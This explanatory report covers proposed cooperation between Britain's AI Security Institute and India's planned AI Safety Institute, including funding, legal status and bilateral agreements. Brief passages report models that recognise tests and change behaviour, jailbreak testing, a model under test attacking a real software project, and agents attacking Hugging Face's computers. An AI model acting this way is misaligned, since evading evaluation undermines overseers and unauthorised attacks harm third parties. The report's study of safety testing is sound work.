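# Cooperation between national AI safety and security institutes: the UK and India

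## The proposal to link the British and Indian institutes

On 24 March 2026 Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, called for the AI institutes of the United Kingdom and India to work together. These government bodies test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain founded the first one in November 2023, while Sunak was in office, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. India announced its own, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, in January 2025. Sunak compared the proposed cooperation to the way countries share intelligence about terrorists.

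Sunak was speaking at India House in London, at an event held by the Indian High Commission and a forum of the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association. According to Eastern Eye's *Sunak says India-UK AI alliance can ‘raise the floor for humanity’*, around 70 company heads, politicians and academics attended. The event followed up on the AI summit that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had hosted in New Delhi the month before. Sunak discussed the institutes in a few sentences, and much of his speech was about business, including chip design, Indian IT firms in British public services and the growth of both countries' technology sectors.

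Reports of Sunak's proposal differ slightly. The Indian news agency ANI, whose account ran as New Kerala's *Sunak* (2026), quoted him asking for cooperation between the two countries' institutes. He said joint efforts could protect both countries from the risks of new technology, "just as our intelligence-sharing keeps us safe from shared terrorist threats". In Eastern Eye's version, he wanted closer cooperation between "all of these AI institutes", which would include other countries. In ANI's account, he also suggested using the UK–India Technology Security Initiative, a framework for cooperation on critical technologies that the two governments launched in July 2024. He did not specify in either account what the institutes should exchange, who would pay, or when they should start.

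Sunak had left office in July 2024, so he could propose the link but not order it, and his speech was not British policy. Fortune (2026) described him that March as still a Member of Parliament and also an adviser to Goldman Sachs, Microsoft and Anthropic. ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on outside jobs, had considered the Anthropic role the previous autumn. That role tied him to one of the developers whose models the British institute tests. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also spoke at the event, but Eastern Eye reported no commitment from her.

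Sunak argued partly that the two governments already think alike about AI rules. He said that neither favours the European Union's top-down regulation or (in ANI's version) the ad hoc American response, and that both take a "principles-first, pragmatic, pro-innovation" line. This may help with political goodwill, but it is a weaker argument than it looks, because institutes can cooperate on testing without their governments agreeing on law. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), through which several institutes already work, had among its founding members both the European Commission and the United States, whose approaches Sunak contrasted with those of Britain and India. Britain's position has also changed since he spoke. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to legislate wherever necessary.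 India's high commissioner, Vikram Doraiswami, who spoke at the same London event as Sunak, emphasised growth and the inclusion of poorer people and regions, whereas Sunak talked of threats.

### What an AI safety institute does

Some of these bodies have "security" in their names and others have "safety". In 2023 the British government used "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from AI in general and "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack. The British institute's 2025 name uses "security" more broadly, to cover dangers such as AI help with weapons or cyber attacks. Sunak called the Indian body an "AI Security Institute", but its official name uses "Safety".

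Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes share several features. They are part of government, employ technical specialists, work only on the safety of advanced AI, and cannot regulate. The EU's AI Office does similar work but also enforces a law. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government wrote that its institute would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. If the institute's staff find something alarming in a model, they can tell the developer and ministers but cannot stop its release.

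Most of the work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Testers pick an ability that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into a computer network, then write tasks that require it, run the model on them and score the results. To test safeguards, they try to get around the model's refusals, for instance with prompts that trick it into answering a question it should decline (a "jailbreak"). According to Araujo and colleagues, the British institute's early tests covered cyber attacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, jailbreaks, and models' ability to carry out long sequences of actions on their own.

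The UK government defined an evaluation as a way to understand a system better, and ruled out treating it as a pass/fail test. Araujo and colleagues, however, write that passing or failing should trigger actions decided in advance. Two institutes that agree on a score could therefore still disagree about what to do next.

A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't do enough to draw out the model's best performance, a process specialists call "capability elicitation". A newer difficulty is that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by AAP for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review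 of the science. A second team in another country might well catch poor elicitation, but it would help less with a model that recognises tests, unless the second team's tests looked quite different.

### Why access depends on the developer

Most of the strongest models run on computers that their developers own or rent. Customers send in text and get answers back without receiving a copy of the model. Before release, they cannot do even that. An institute that wants to test a model before release therefore needs either the developer's permission or a legal power to demand access.

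Britain has relied on companies to grant access to their models voluntarily. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that the institute's evaluations would depend on access to frontier systems, and pointed to a pledge by leading companies to give the institute's predecessor priority access. In April 2024 journalists reported that some companies were not cooperating, which the institute denied. The AI Security Institute now lists access to leading models before deployment among its resources. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government probably helps, because a company that refuses a voluntary request may later receive a binding one.

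In July 2026, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said that India was in talks with the United States about access to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and other companies use a powerful model to secure critical software. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that India wanted to stress-test its own digital systems, and that Krishnan thought models already available could handle 60 to 70 per cent of the work. Although this was not a safety evaluation of the model, Indian officials still had to ask a foreign government about a private company's product. A partnership with Britain would not solve that problem by itself, since the British institute gets its access from the developers and can't simply pass it on.

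The exception is models that developers publish for anyone to download. Any institute with enough computing power can run them without asking the developer. These models are also the hardest to contain within one country's borders.

### Why governments look for partners

Governments proposed cooperation between AI safety institutes soon after the first ones were founded. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and made it a permanent institute that November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, which declared that they wanted to build an international network.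 The network first met in San Francisco that November. India, which had not yet announced an institute, was not a party to the Seoul statement or a founding member of the network.

The most common argument for cooperation is that the risks cross borders. When a Californian company releases a model, people in London and Delhi are using it within hours, and any flaw in its safeguards reaches them too. In October 2026 Narayan applied this argument to openly distributed models in particular, saying that no country can isolate itself from them or meet the challenge alone.

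Skills are scarce as well. When Araujo and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2024, they counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one, but only the British institute had published substantial work on specific evaluations. Japan's institute planned to use tests developed by others and do no research and development itself. Working with a more experienced partner can therefore save a newer institute some years of trial and error. The benefit to the experienced partner is less obvious and has to come from things it lacks, such as knowledge of other languages or of how people use AI in another country. Some knowledge will not be shared under any agreement. The UK government gave as one reason for having a state institute that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive information.

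For AI developers, each new institute can mean another request for access, another set of questions, and perhaps a result that contradicts an earlier one. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to work out common rules for evaluation. If two institutes accept each other's tests, a developer has to go through the process only once. However, Araujo and colleagues point out that companies may not want sensitive data about their models to circulate among several governments, since each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. A British–Indian partnership could make developers more or less willing to cooperate, depending largely on whether it let them control where their data went.

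### Four forms of cooperation

Cooperation can take several forms, which differ considerably in cost and in the trust they require. The Seoul text lists possible steps of three kinds: sharing information, testing together, and agreeing on methods and standards. Exchanging staff, which the text does not mention by name, is a fourth.

Sharing information is the form of cooperation closest to what Sunak's comparison suggests. If British testers found a way to make a widely used model give instructions for attacking a power grid, they could warn their Indian counterparts before the method spread. The institutes might also exchange findings about a model's abilities and limits, or reports of accidents and misuse. This needs little equipment, but it requires rules about who else may see the material. If a finding came from confidential access, the developer may also have a say. In 2023 the UK government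 undertook to share results with countries where advanced models would be in use, as far as it could do so safely and appropriately. India fits that description, but the undertaking left Britain to judge what was appropriate.

In joint testing, two teams run the same tasks on the same model and compare results, or they split the work. For example, one might test a model's safeguards in English while the other tests them in Hindi and Tamil. Disagreement can be as useful as agreement, because it may expose a fault in the method. Both teams need access to the model, so models that are already public are the obvious place to begin.

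Staff exchange would put an Indian tester in the London team for some months, or a British one in an Indian laboratory. A lot of elicitation is a craft that people learn by working next to someone skilled in it. A visitor may see confidential material about companies or national security, so the host has to decide in advance what the visitor can't see. The British plans of 2023 provided for secondments into the institute from companies and civil society organisations, but did not mention foreign governments.

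For a British result to be usable in India, the two institutes would have to settle on common methods, including how many attempts a model gets at each task, what tools it may use, and how to report uncertainty. Some of this is possible without any agreement, because anyone can use Inspect, the software for running evaluations that the British institute publishes. Standards go further, because they are shared rules for industry and governments. They normally come from slower bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The institutes supply those bodies with evidence and draft methods.

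### The position in December 2026

Eight months after Sunak's speech, a serving minister also discussed working with India on AI security. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, who has a cabinet seat, spoke to ANI on 3 December 2026 at the Global Technology Summit in Delhi. His priorities for work with India were semiconductors, the adoption of AI in areas such as health care and public services, and AI security. Webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026) reported him as saying that Britain had led the way on security, that India had deep interests in the subject, and that the two countries trusted each other enough to do "a lot more together". He also thought that they could lead in shaping a wider international understanding of technical standards, which Britain plans to pursue through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

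The Indian government used similar language. The Hindustan Times article *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the same summit that AI made both national capability and trusted partners crucial.

Narayan's remarks carry more weight than Sunak's because he speaks for the government and oversees the British institute, but he made no specific commitments. The official announcement of his visit, the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026), covered four company pilots and a student hackathon but did not mention an agreement between the institutes.

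## What each institute can bring

A partnership between institutes needs an organisation on each side that can take on work and deliver it. Britain has one. India's government has announced an institute and funds research under the same programme, but in October 2026 a senior official said the institute had yet to be formally constituted. Anyone who wants to build the link that Sunak proposed first has to find out who in Delhi can act for the Indian side, and with what staff and money.

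### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham divided that department's work among others. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* of 22 July 2026. At the end of November the institute was still listed on its website as part of the old department, but the website is probably out of date, since the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in September.

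A directorate has no legal identity apart from its department, so the Cabinet Office would presumably have to sign any formal agreement with India.

The institute's leadership has also changed. Jade Leung, who spoke at the London event in March as chief technology officer, left that post at the end of September. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The institute's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November.

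HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for research, testing new systems and developing technical standards, but did not say over how many years. Listed separately from the institute, the same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for the lab to use their models. For an Indian team interested in disease surveillance or in protecting power grids, the natural British partner may be one of these newer bodies.

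The institute's most useful recent result for India concerns freely downloadable, or "open-weight", models. The institute compared how well these models and the best closed models could carry out cyber attacks. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern holds, a skill that British testers find in a closed model today will be available in about half a year to anyone with enough hardware, and no developer will be able to withdraw it. An early British warning would therefore help the people who defend Indian networks, even if they never got to use the closed model themselves.

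The institute has also published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, based on large-scale experiments, and a general survey of its findings, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, a leading developer. It has made mistakes (in a July 2026 test, a model it was running attacked a real software project), but a partner can read and criticise its published work before agreeing to anything.

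### India's hub and spokes

India planned a different structure for its institute, which belongs to the Safe & Trusted AI pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the Indian government on science, described the institute as "incubated" by the Mission and organised as a hub with spokes. The hub is the centre within the Mission, and the spokes are universities, research bodies and companies that join it and take up projects.

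IndiaAI, the body that runs the Mission, explained how this would work when it called for partners on 9 May 2025. Universities, research institutions, companies, start-ups and government agencies could all apply if they had AI expertise and suitable infrastructure. Each organisation could submit only one proposal, although joint bids were welcome. A successful applicant sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The institute then divides the technical work among the cells, according to what each is good at and what it offered to do, and can reassign the work as needs change. IndiaAI later extended the original 9 June deadline by a month. Its page for the call does not list the partners it chose.

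IndiaAI gave the institute four tasks:

- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems
- frameworks and guidelines for governing AI in India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing the country for the next generation of AI systems

The British institute would recognise the work on measurement and on future systems. It does much less of the rest.

The design makes sense for a country of India's size. A cell in Chennai can test a model in Tamil with people who speak Tamil at home, and the government doesn't have to compete with private companies to hire a large central staff. The design also has drawbacks for a foreign partner. Staff spread across a dozen campuses, with a few people at each, may learn capability elicitation more slowly than the same total number working in one room. Companies can host cells, so the hub will have to make sure that no company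 assesses its own products. British testers will want to know which cell will receive confidential information before they share it.

India's main policy document on AI, the India AI Governance Guidelines, also includes a role for the institute. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the guidelines in November 2025. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, the ministry based them on seven principles, or "sutras", and put innovation ahead of restraint. It also recommended setting up three national bodies: an AI Governance Group, a Technology & Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) lists the institute's work as safety testing, standards and evaluation.

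The ministry chose to rely mainly on existing laws and sector regulators, without a general AI law. An Indian tester who found a dangerous fault in a bank's chatbot would therefore presumably report it to the Reserve Bank of India, which set up a committee on AI in finance in December 2024. There is no obvious regulator to tell about a fault in a general-purpose model, because such models are used across sectors.

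### Whether the Indian institute exists yet

Official and press accounts conflict on the status of India's institute. Sunak said in March 2026 that India had established it in 2025, and official sources support him. IndiaAI's call for partners also described the institute as established, and so did the government's 2025 written reply to parliament, as reported by Lokmat Times. In the month of Sunak's speech, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already building safety, security and trust in AI.

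Other statements suggest that India has not finished establishing its institute. In November 2025 the ministry recommended establishing one, and the government's press office repeated the recommendation in February 2026. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece published on 1 October, also called for one. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary at the ministry, told a conference in New Delhi that 13 projects were in place under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), he said the Mission meant to add more after the "formal constitution of the AI Safety Institute".

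Shrivastava's account deserves the most weight. He helps run the programme, he spoke more recently than the other officials, and he had no reason to make the institute sound less finished than it was. The newspaper paraphrased his words about formal constitution, so the exact wording has little legal significance. His statement is also consistent with the earlier ones. The government has announced an institute, given it a mandate and invited partners to join, but has not yet established it as a distinct body, whether by executive order, by registering a society or company, or by an Act. The newspaper reported neither a date for this nor a legal form.

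The number of projects fits this reading. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, about a first round of projects, and said that it was still consulting industry, academics and civil society on how an institute should work. That round produced eight projects. In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five more, which a committee had picked from over 400 proposals. The total of 13 matches the figure Shrivastava gave a year later, so the pillar seems to have added no projects in between. The institute had little to do with these 13 projects, since the Mission invited bids for both rounds before the minister announced the institute.

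The Indian institute's lack of a legal form need not hold up cooperation, since the British institute is not a separate legal body either. The British institute does have directors, staff and a budget, and a partner should ask India about these. Until the Indian government formally sets up its institute, the working counterpart is the IndiaAI Mission within the ministry, and Shrivastava is the obvious person to write to. Technical work could begin with one or two of the research groups that already run projects.

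### Money and computing power

The Mission's five-year budget is ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), published by India's parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Safe & Trusted AI gets ₹20.46 crore, or about 0.2 per cent of the total. The Mission set aside five times that amount for overheads and contingencies.

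At recent exchange rates ₹20.46 crore is roughly £2 million, and it has to cover the projects as well as the institute. The British institute received about sixty times as much in extra funding in October 2026. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because researchers cost less in India and many of those in the cells will already have a university salary. The Indian figure also dates from the plan of March 2024, when there was no institute to pay for, and the government may since have found money elsewhere. Even so, £2 million would not pay for a testing team like the British one.

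telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* reported that the government cut the Mission's total allocation to ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, from ₹2,000 crore the year before, which officials called part of a deliberate strategy. The cut is weak evidence about the safety pillar's funding, because the pillar's share is so small that the government could triple it while barely changing the total.

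Computing power takes the largest part of the budget, ₹4,563.36 crore, for a national pool of 10,000 or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. This preference is long-standing. Indian experts and officials told the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, that access to computing was at least as important as safety and risk, which they saw as the main concern of Britain and the United States. The pool could still help safety work, because running a large open-weight model takes many GPUs at once, and a cell with a guaranteed share of the pool could run one without asking any foreign company. A British partner should ask early whether the cells will get such a share.

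The table sets out the position of the two institutes, with dates where the facts may change.

| | British institute | Indian institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Directorate of a government department | Programme of the IndiaAI Mission; formal constitution still to come (October 2026) |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office (since July 2026) | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, through the IndiaAI Mission |
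| Budget | £120 million on top of existing funds (October 2026) | Part of ₹20.46 crore, about £2 million, over five years (plan of March 2024) |
| Staff | Its own technical staff, under two directors (November 2026) | Researchers in cells at partner organisations (design of May 2025) |
| Computing power | Enough to test leading open and closed models for cyber skills (2026) | Might draw on a national pool of 10,000 or more GPUs (plan of March 2024) |
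| Access to unreleased models | From developers, who grant it voluntarily | Ministry in talks with the US about one restricted model (July 2026) |
| Subjects | Cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, safeguards, long autonomous tasks, persuasion | Bias, privacy, machine unlearning, explainability, auditing, resilience (projects of 2024–25) |
| Output | *Frontier AI Trends Report*, study in *Science*, comparison of open and closed models, Inspect testing software | 13 projects in place (October 2026) |

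### Different priorities

The British institute concentrates on a few severe dangers. The Treasury mentioned cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats" when it explained its October 2026 package. The institute's tests of long autonomous tasks are relevant to another fear, that people could lose control of AI systems.

The government told the Rajya Sabha that the first eight Indian projects included work on reducing bias, tools for protecting privacy, methods for auditing algorithms, and "explainable AI", which means getting a system to show why it reached a decision. They also covered machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data without training it again from scratch. Judging by their themes, none of the eight was about weapons or cyber attacks. The second round added resilience testing and more work on bias.

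Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, particularly worry Indian ministers. On 8 October 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation that would cover deepfakes, harm to users and AI safety more generally. He called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026).

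Much of the difference comes from India's position in the industry. Chetan Mangalwedhe, the head of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India was "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". In such a country, people encounter AI mostly in use, such as when a system turns down a loan or misunderstands a farmer. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing firm AiEnsured, said in the same article that tests for India would need to account for language, regional accents, gender, caste, religion and income. He also wanted an independent regulator with the power to delay the release of an unsafe frontier model, so a focus on bias does not rule out concern about severe risks.

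The Indian government has been moving unevenly towards the British list. In late September 2026, IT ministry officials were still saying that India had no reason to slow down and that its focus was on applications, though they were also concerned about safety, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Two weeks later, Shrivastava talked about Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said there was a dire need for proper regulation and guardrails. Vaishnaw's consultation paper was then delayed. On 6 December the ministry attributed the delay to progress in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The ministry would probably now welcome a British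 offer to share what Britain knows about such models, though few officials there would have been interested two years ago.

### The missing benchmark

In remarks reported the same day as Shrivastava's, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur who works on AI, said more bluntly that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare models on equal terms. Vatsa added that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India.

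How far he is right depends on how "safety benchmark" is defined. A university's data set for measuring caste bias in a model's answers counts under a broad definition, but not if the term means a test that developers around the world run before a release. Under the narrower definition the complaint is serious, because the failures that get noticed are largely the ones benchmarks measure. If developers check their safeguards only in English, they have no score showing that the same safeguards fail in Marathi, and no target to improve on.

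Business Standard reported no reply from Shrivastava. The closest thing to an official answer is the institute's 2025 mandate, which lists benchmarks among its first tasks but is still only a plan. Mangalwedhe had made much the same point as Vatsa two weeks earlier, saying that India's immediate need was the ability to test AI systems independently rather than another set of principles.

A benchmark would also make a good first joint project. It requires no secret information or access to unreleased models, and an academic group could begin before the government settles the institute's legal form. Indian researchers would have to write the tasks, since translated English questions would miss insults that depend on caste or scams that imitate an Indian government scheme. The British institute could help with scoring and statistics, and run the finished benchmark on models the Indian team can't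 access.

### What each side would gain

India would gain mostly skill and advance warning. British testers could pass on three years' experience of elicitation, and Indian researchers could use British results to judge which dangers are about to appear in open-weight models. A few months' notice is valuable to a ministry that has just postponed a policy paper because the technology changed. India is outside the international network of institutes, so a direct link with the UK institute would also help it join discussions of testing methods that it now mostly follows from a distance.

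Britain would gain most from India's help with languages. If a model's safeguards are weaker in Hindi or Telugu, anyone with a translation tool, in Britain or elsewhere, can exploit the weakness by asking dangerous questions in those languages. Britain also has large communities who speak Punjabi, Bengali, Gujarati and Urdu, and its public services will be using AI to talk to them.

India can also show what happens when a government uses AI on a very large scale. The agriculture department told the parliamentary committee that its chatbot for farmers, Kisan e-Mitra, works in 11 regional languages, handles over 8,000 queries a day and has answered more than 9.5 million. In 2025 the government sent monsoon forecasts made with AI to 38 million farmers. The department admitted that nobody knows who is liable for the lost crop if a system recommends the wrong dose of fertiliser. British testers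 could learn things from records of how such services fail that they can't learn in a laboratory. The records would also be useful to the Cabinet Office, which is now in charge of both the British institute and the spread of AI through British public services. But the Indian institute doesn't run these services, so it would have to get the records from the ministries that do. A British partner should find out whether it can before relying on them.

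Britain might also gain some influence. Some people the Carnegie Endowment interviewed in 2024 thought an Indian institute could be a bridge between richer and poorer countries, although others feared another layer of bureaucracy. British methods would be used more widely in Asia and Africa if an Indian institute had helped design them, but that would require giving Indian researchers a real say in what gets tested. The Hindustan Times piece warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India "will inherit their answers". The same would happen if the British institute supplied all the tests and the Indian institute only ran them.

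## What the UK and India have agreed so far

The British and Indian governments have had a shared framework for work on AI since July 2024, but their AI institutes do not appear to have an agreement with each other. Most of what the governments have published about AI is statements of intent. Most of the money they have announced has gone to telecoms, minerals and general research.

### The research memorandum of April 2023

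The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on research and innovation in April 2023, when neither had an AI institute. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) sets out in writing what the parties intend to do together, and normally has no legal force. This one promotes cooperation between government agencies and universities, among others. It was still in use in February 2026, when India's science minister, Jitendra Singh, reviewed progress under it with Narayan at the Delhi AI summit, according to *Union Minister Jitendra Singh meets UK’s AI and Online Safety Minister* (2026) from News On AIR, the Indian state broadcaster.

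The agreement signed in 2023 had some funding from the start. On 26 April 2023, at a meeting of the UK–India Science and Innovation Council in London, the UK announced £16 million for joint projects, which the Indian government matched. The British money came from UKRI, the country's main public funder of research. *UK and India commit to research and innovation collaboration* (UKRI, 2023) lists AI as only one of several subjects, alongside earthquakes and animal health.

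### The Technology Security Initiative

The main framework is the UK–India Technology Security Initiative (TSI), which Keir Starmer and Modi launched on 24 July 2024. *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative*, an assessment for the think tank Carnegie India (Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025), describes how it began. In January 2023 India and the United States launched a programme on critical technologies led by their national security advisers. On the way home from Washington, India's adviser stopped in London to meet his British counterpart, Tim Barrow. Sunak, Starmer's predecessor as prime minister, broke with protocol by dropping in on the meeting, and the British side told the Indians that it found the American arrangement attractive. When Sunak suggested in March 2026 that the institutes use the TSI, he was recommending a structure he had shown interest in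 while in office.

The UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024) sets out the two governments' plans for seven fields: telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced materials. Many of the plans are only to "explore" something or "seek" opportunities. The trade body techUK (2025) described the initiative as "signed", but the published text is a policy paper without signatures or a budget. It states what the governments intend to do and sets up a way of managing the work.

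On AI, the two governments said they would make their approaches to governing the technology more compatible and work together more closely in bodies such as the G20 and the United Nations. They also planned to:

- set up a mechanism for collaborating and exchanging policy on uses of AI
- run joint challenges to detect bias in algorithms, create a platform for developing and testing ways to reduce it, and hold a conference on the subject
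- prepare for a joint Centre for Responsible AI, using work by IIT Madras, the Indian Institute of Science, and the universities of Southampton and Oxford
- explore sharing knowledge about machine learning models and the governance of data
- encourage cooperation between British centres such as the Alan Turing Institute and Indian institutions
- commission an expert report on where to collaborate next
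- organise trade missions and support research partnerships.

The plan for a bias-testing platform is closest to the work of an AI safety institute, and it fits Indian priorities better than British ones. The two governments did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities or getting access to models before release. They welcomed the results of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit but did not mention the institute that Britain had founded there, and India had not yet set up its own.

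### Who runs the Initiative

The two national security advisers coordinate the TSI and choose its priorities, and their deputies are supposed to review progress every six months. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that the deputies first met in London at the end of January 2025, which was on schedule, and expected the advisers to hold their own review that summer. Below them, a different pair of ministries handles each field. According to the factsheet, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) were to handle AI through an existing forum, the Strategic Tech Dialogue.

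This arrangement could help the institutes, because their parent departments already talked to each other through it. Chaudhuri and colleagues also thought supervision by the security advisers could reduce friction within each country's bureaucracy. If MeitY wanted to receive a sensitive British finding and another Indian ministry objected, the Indian adviser's office could presumably settle the dispute.

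Burnham broke up DSIT, the British half of the pairing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* that most of its work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds. The Cabinet Office will probably take over the TSI's work on AI, since it now houses the institute, and it announced Narayan's visit in December. But Reynolds is now responsible for science, so Indian officials may want to ask which department will attend the next Strategic Tech Dialogue.

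### The Bengaluru conference and the joint AI centre

The first UK–India Conference on AI took place in Bengaluru in February 2025, seven months after the TSI's launch. It is one of the few AI items in the TSI that the governments have completed. The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025) reported that the governments, in a statement for the TSI's first anniversary that July, counted the conference as a milestone and credited it with advancing responsible AI. That claim is too general to check. The governments also said they aimed to set up a joint centre for AI.

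On 24 July 2025, the day of the anniversary statement, Modi and Starmer endorsed a much broader plan for relations between the two countries, published by the UK government as *India-UK Vision 2035* (2025). It covers growth, technology, defence, climate and education, and the foreign ministers review it once a year. The review gives the two governments a second scheduled occasion to discuss AI, alongside many other subjects.

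By October 2025, the two governments described the joint AI centre as established, no longer as an aim. When Starmer visited Mumbai that month, he and Modi "expressed happiness at the establishment" of the centre, according to the UK government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025). They said it would promote responsible and trustworthy AI in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. They announced at least £24 million of joint funding for a new telecoms centre in the same list, but gave no figure for the AI centre. UKRI did not include the AI centre among the programmes it launched during the visit.

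The centre may well have started work since then, but neither government mentioned it in its account of the foreign ministers' review in June 2026, nor did the Cabinet Office when it announced Narayan's visit that December. Until someone names its director or shows that it has a budget, it is safer to treat the centre as a commitment by two prime ministers than as an organisation that could take on work.

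If the centre does exist, it could be useful to the institutes. The 2024 plan was for a centre made up of experts from universities and industry. An Indian university in the centre could also host one of the Indian institute's cells, and its researchers would then already know British colleagues. But the centre's four subjects are all areas where people apply AI, so it would probably be more useful for dealing with a faulty medical chatbot than with a model that can help build a weapon.

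### Ministers' meetings in 2026

Narayan, then a junior minister, went to Delhi in February 2026 for India's AI summit, in a delegation led by David Lammy, the deputy prime minister. On 17 February he met Pemmasani Chandra Sekhar, India's junior communications minister. They reviewed progress under the TSI and reaffirmed their countries' commitment to strengthening cooperation in AI and telecoms, according to News On AIR's *India, UK reaffirm commitment to strengthen cooperation in AI and telecommunications technologies* (2026). He met Singh on 20 February. Neither Indian minister was in charge of MeitY, where the AI institute sits. The British government said in a press release, republished by NewsX (2026), that the two countries were investing tens of millions in research in areas such as batteries, rural telecoms and genomic medicine.

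The first annual review of Vision 2035 followed on 4 June, when the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, met Jaishankar in Delhi. They said they were satisfied with the TSI's work on AI and critical minerals. The concrete results were in fields other than AI, according to News On AIR's *EAM Dr S Jaishankar, UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper review progress* (2026): approval for a University of Liverpool campus in Bengaluru, work on minerals, and a memorandum between King's College London and India's National Maritime Foundation to set up a centre for maritime security. The memorandum is a useful precedent because the two institutions made their own agreement with both governments' support.

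Cooper talked about AI safety on that trip, but mainly in China. In Shenzhen, her stop before Delhi, she pressed for international standards and cooperation on AI safety and security, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India*. She also said, in a remark covering both countries, that Britain was strengthening its partnerships on AI security. In Delhi, New Kerala's *India-UK Strengthen Ties* (2026) quoted her as saying that the two sides had discussed AI that day and that some of their start-ups were already cooperating. These remarks are weak evidence of an Indian commitment on AI security.

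That month, Modi and Starmer also welcomed progress on technology when they met at the G7 summit in France, and India's new high commissioner in London, P. Kumaran, discussed AI with Emran Mian, the top civil servant at DSIT, as IANS's *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies* (2026) reported. About five weeks later, Starmer was out of office and DSIT no longer existed.

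Reynolds and Singh met on 12 October for the eighth Science and Innovation Council. They discussed space, civil nuclear energy, research and emerging technologies, according to IANS's *India, UK explore cooperation in space, civil nuclear energy and emerging technologies* (2026). Singh also named AI, quantum technology and cybersecurity.

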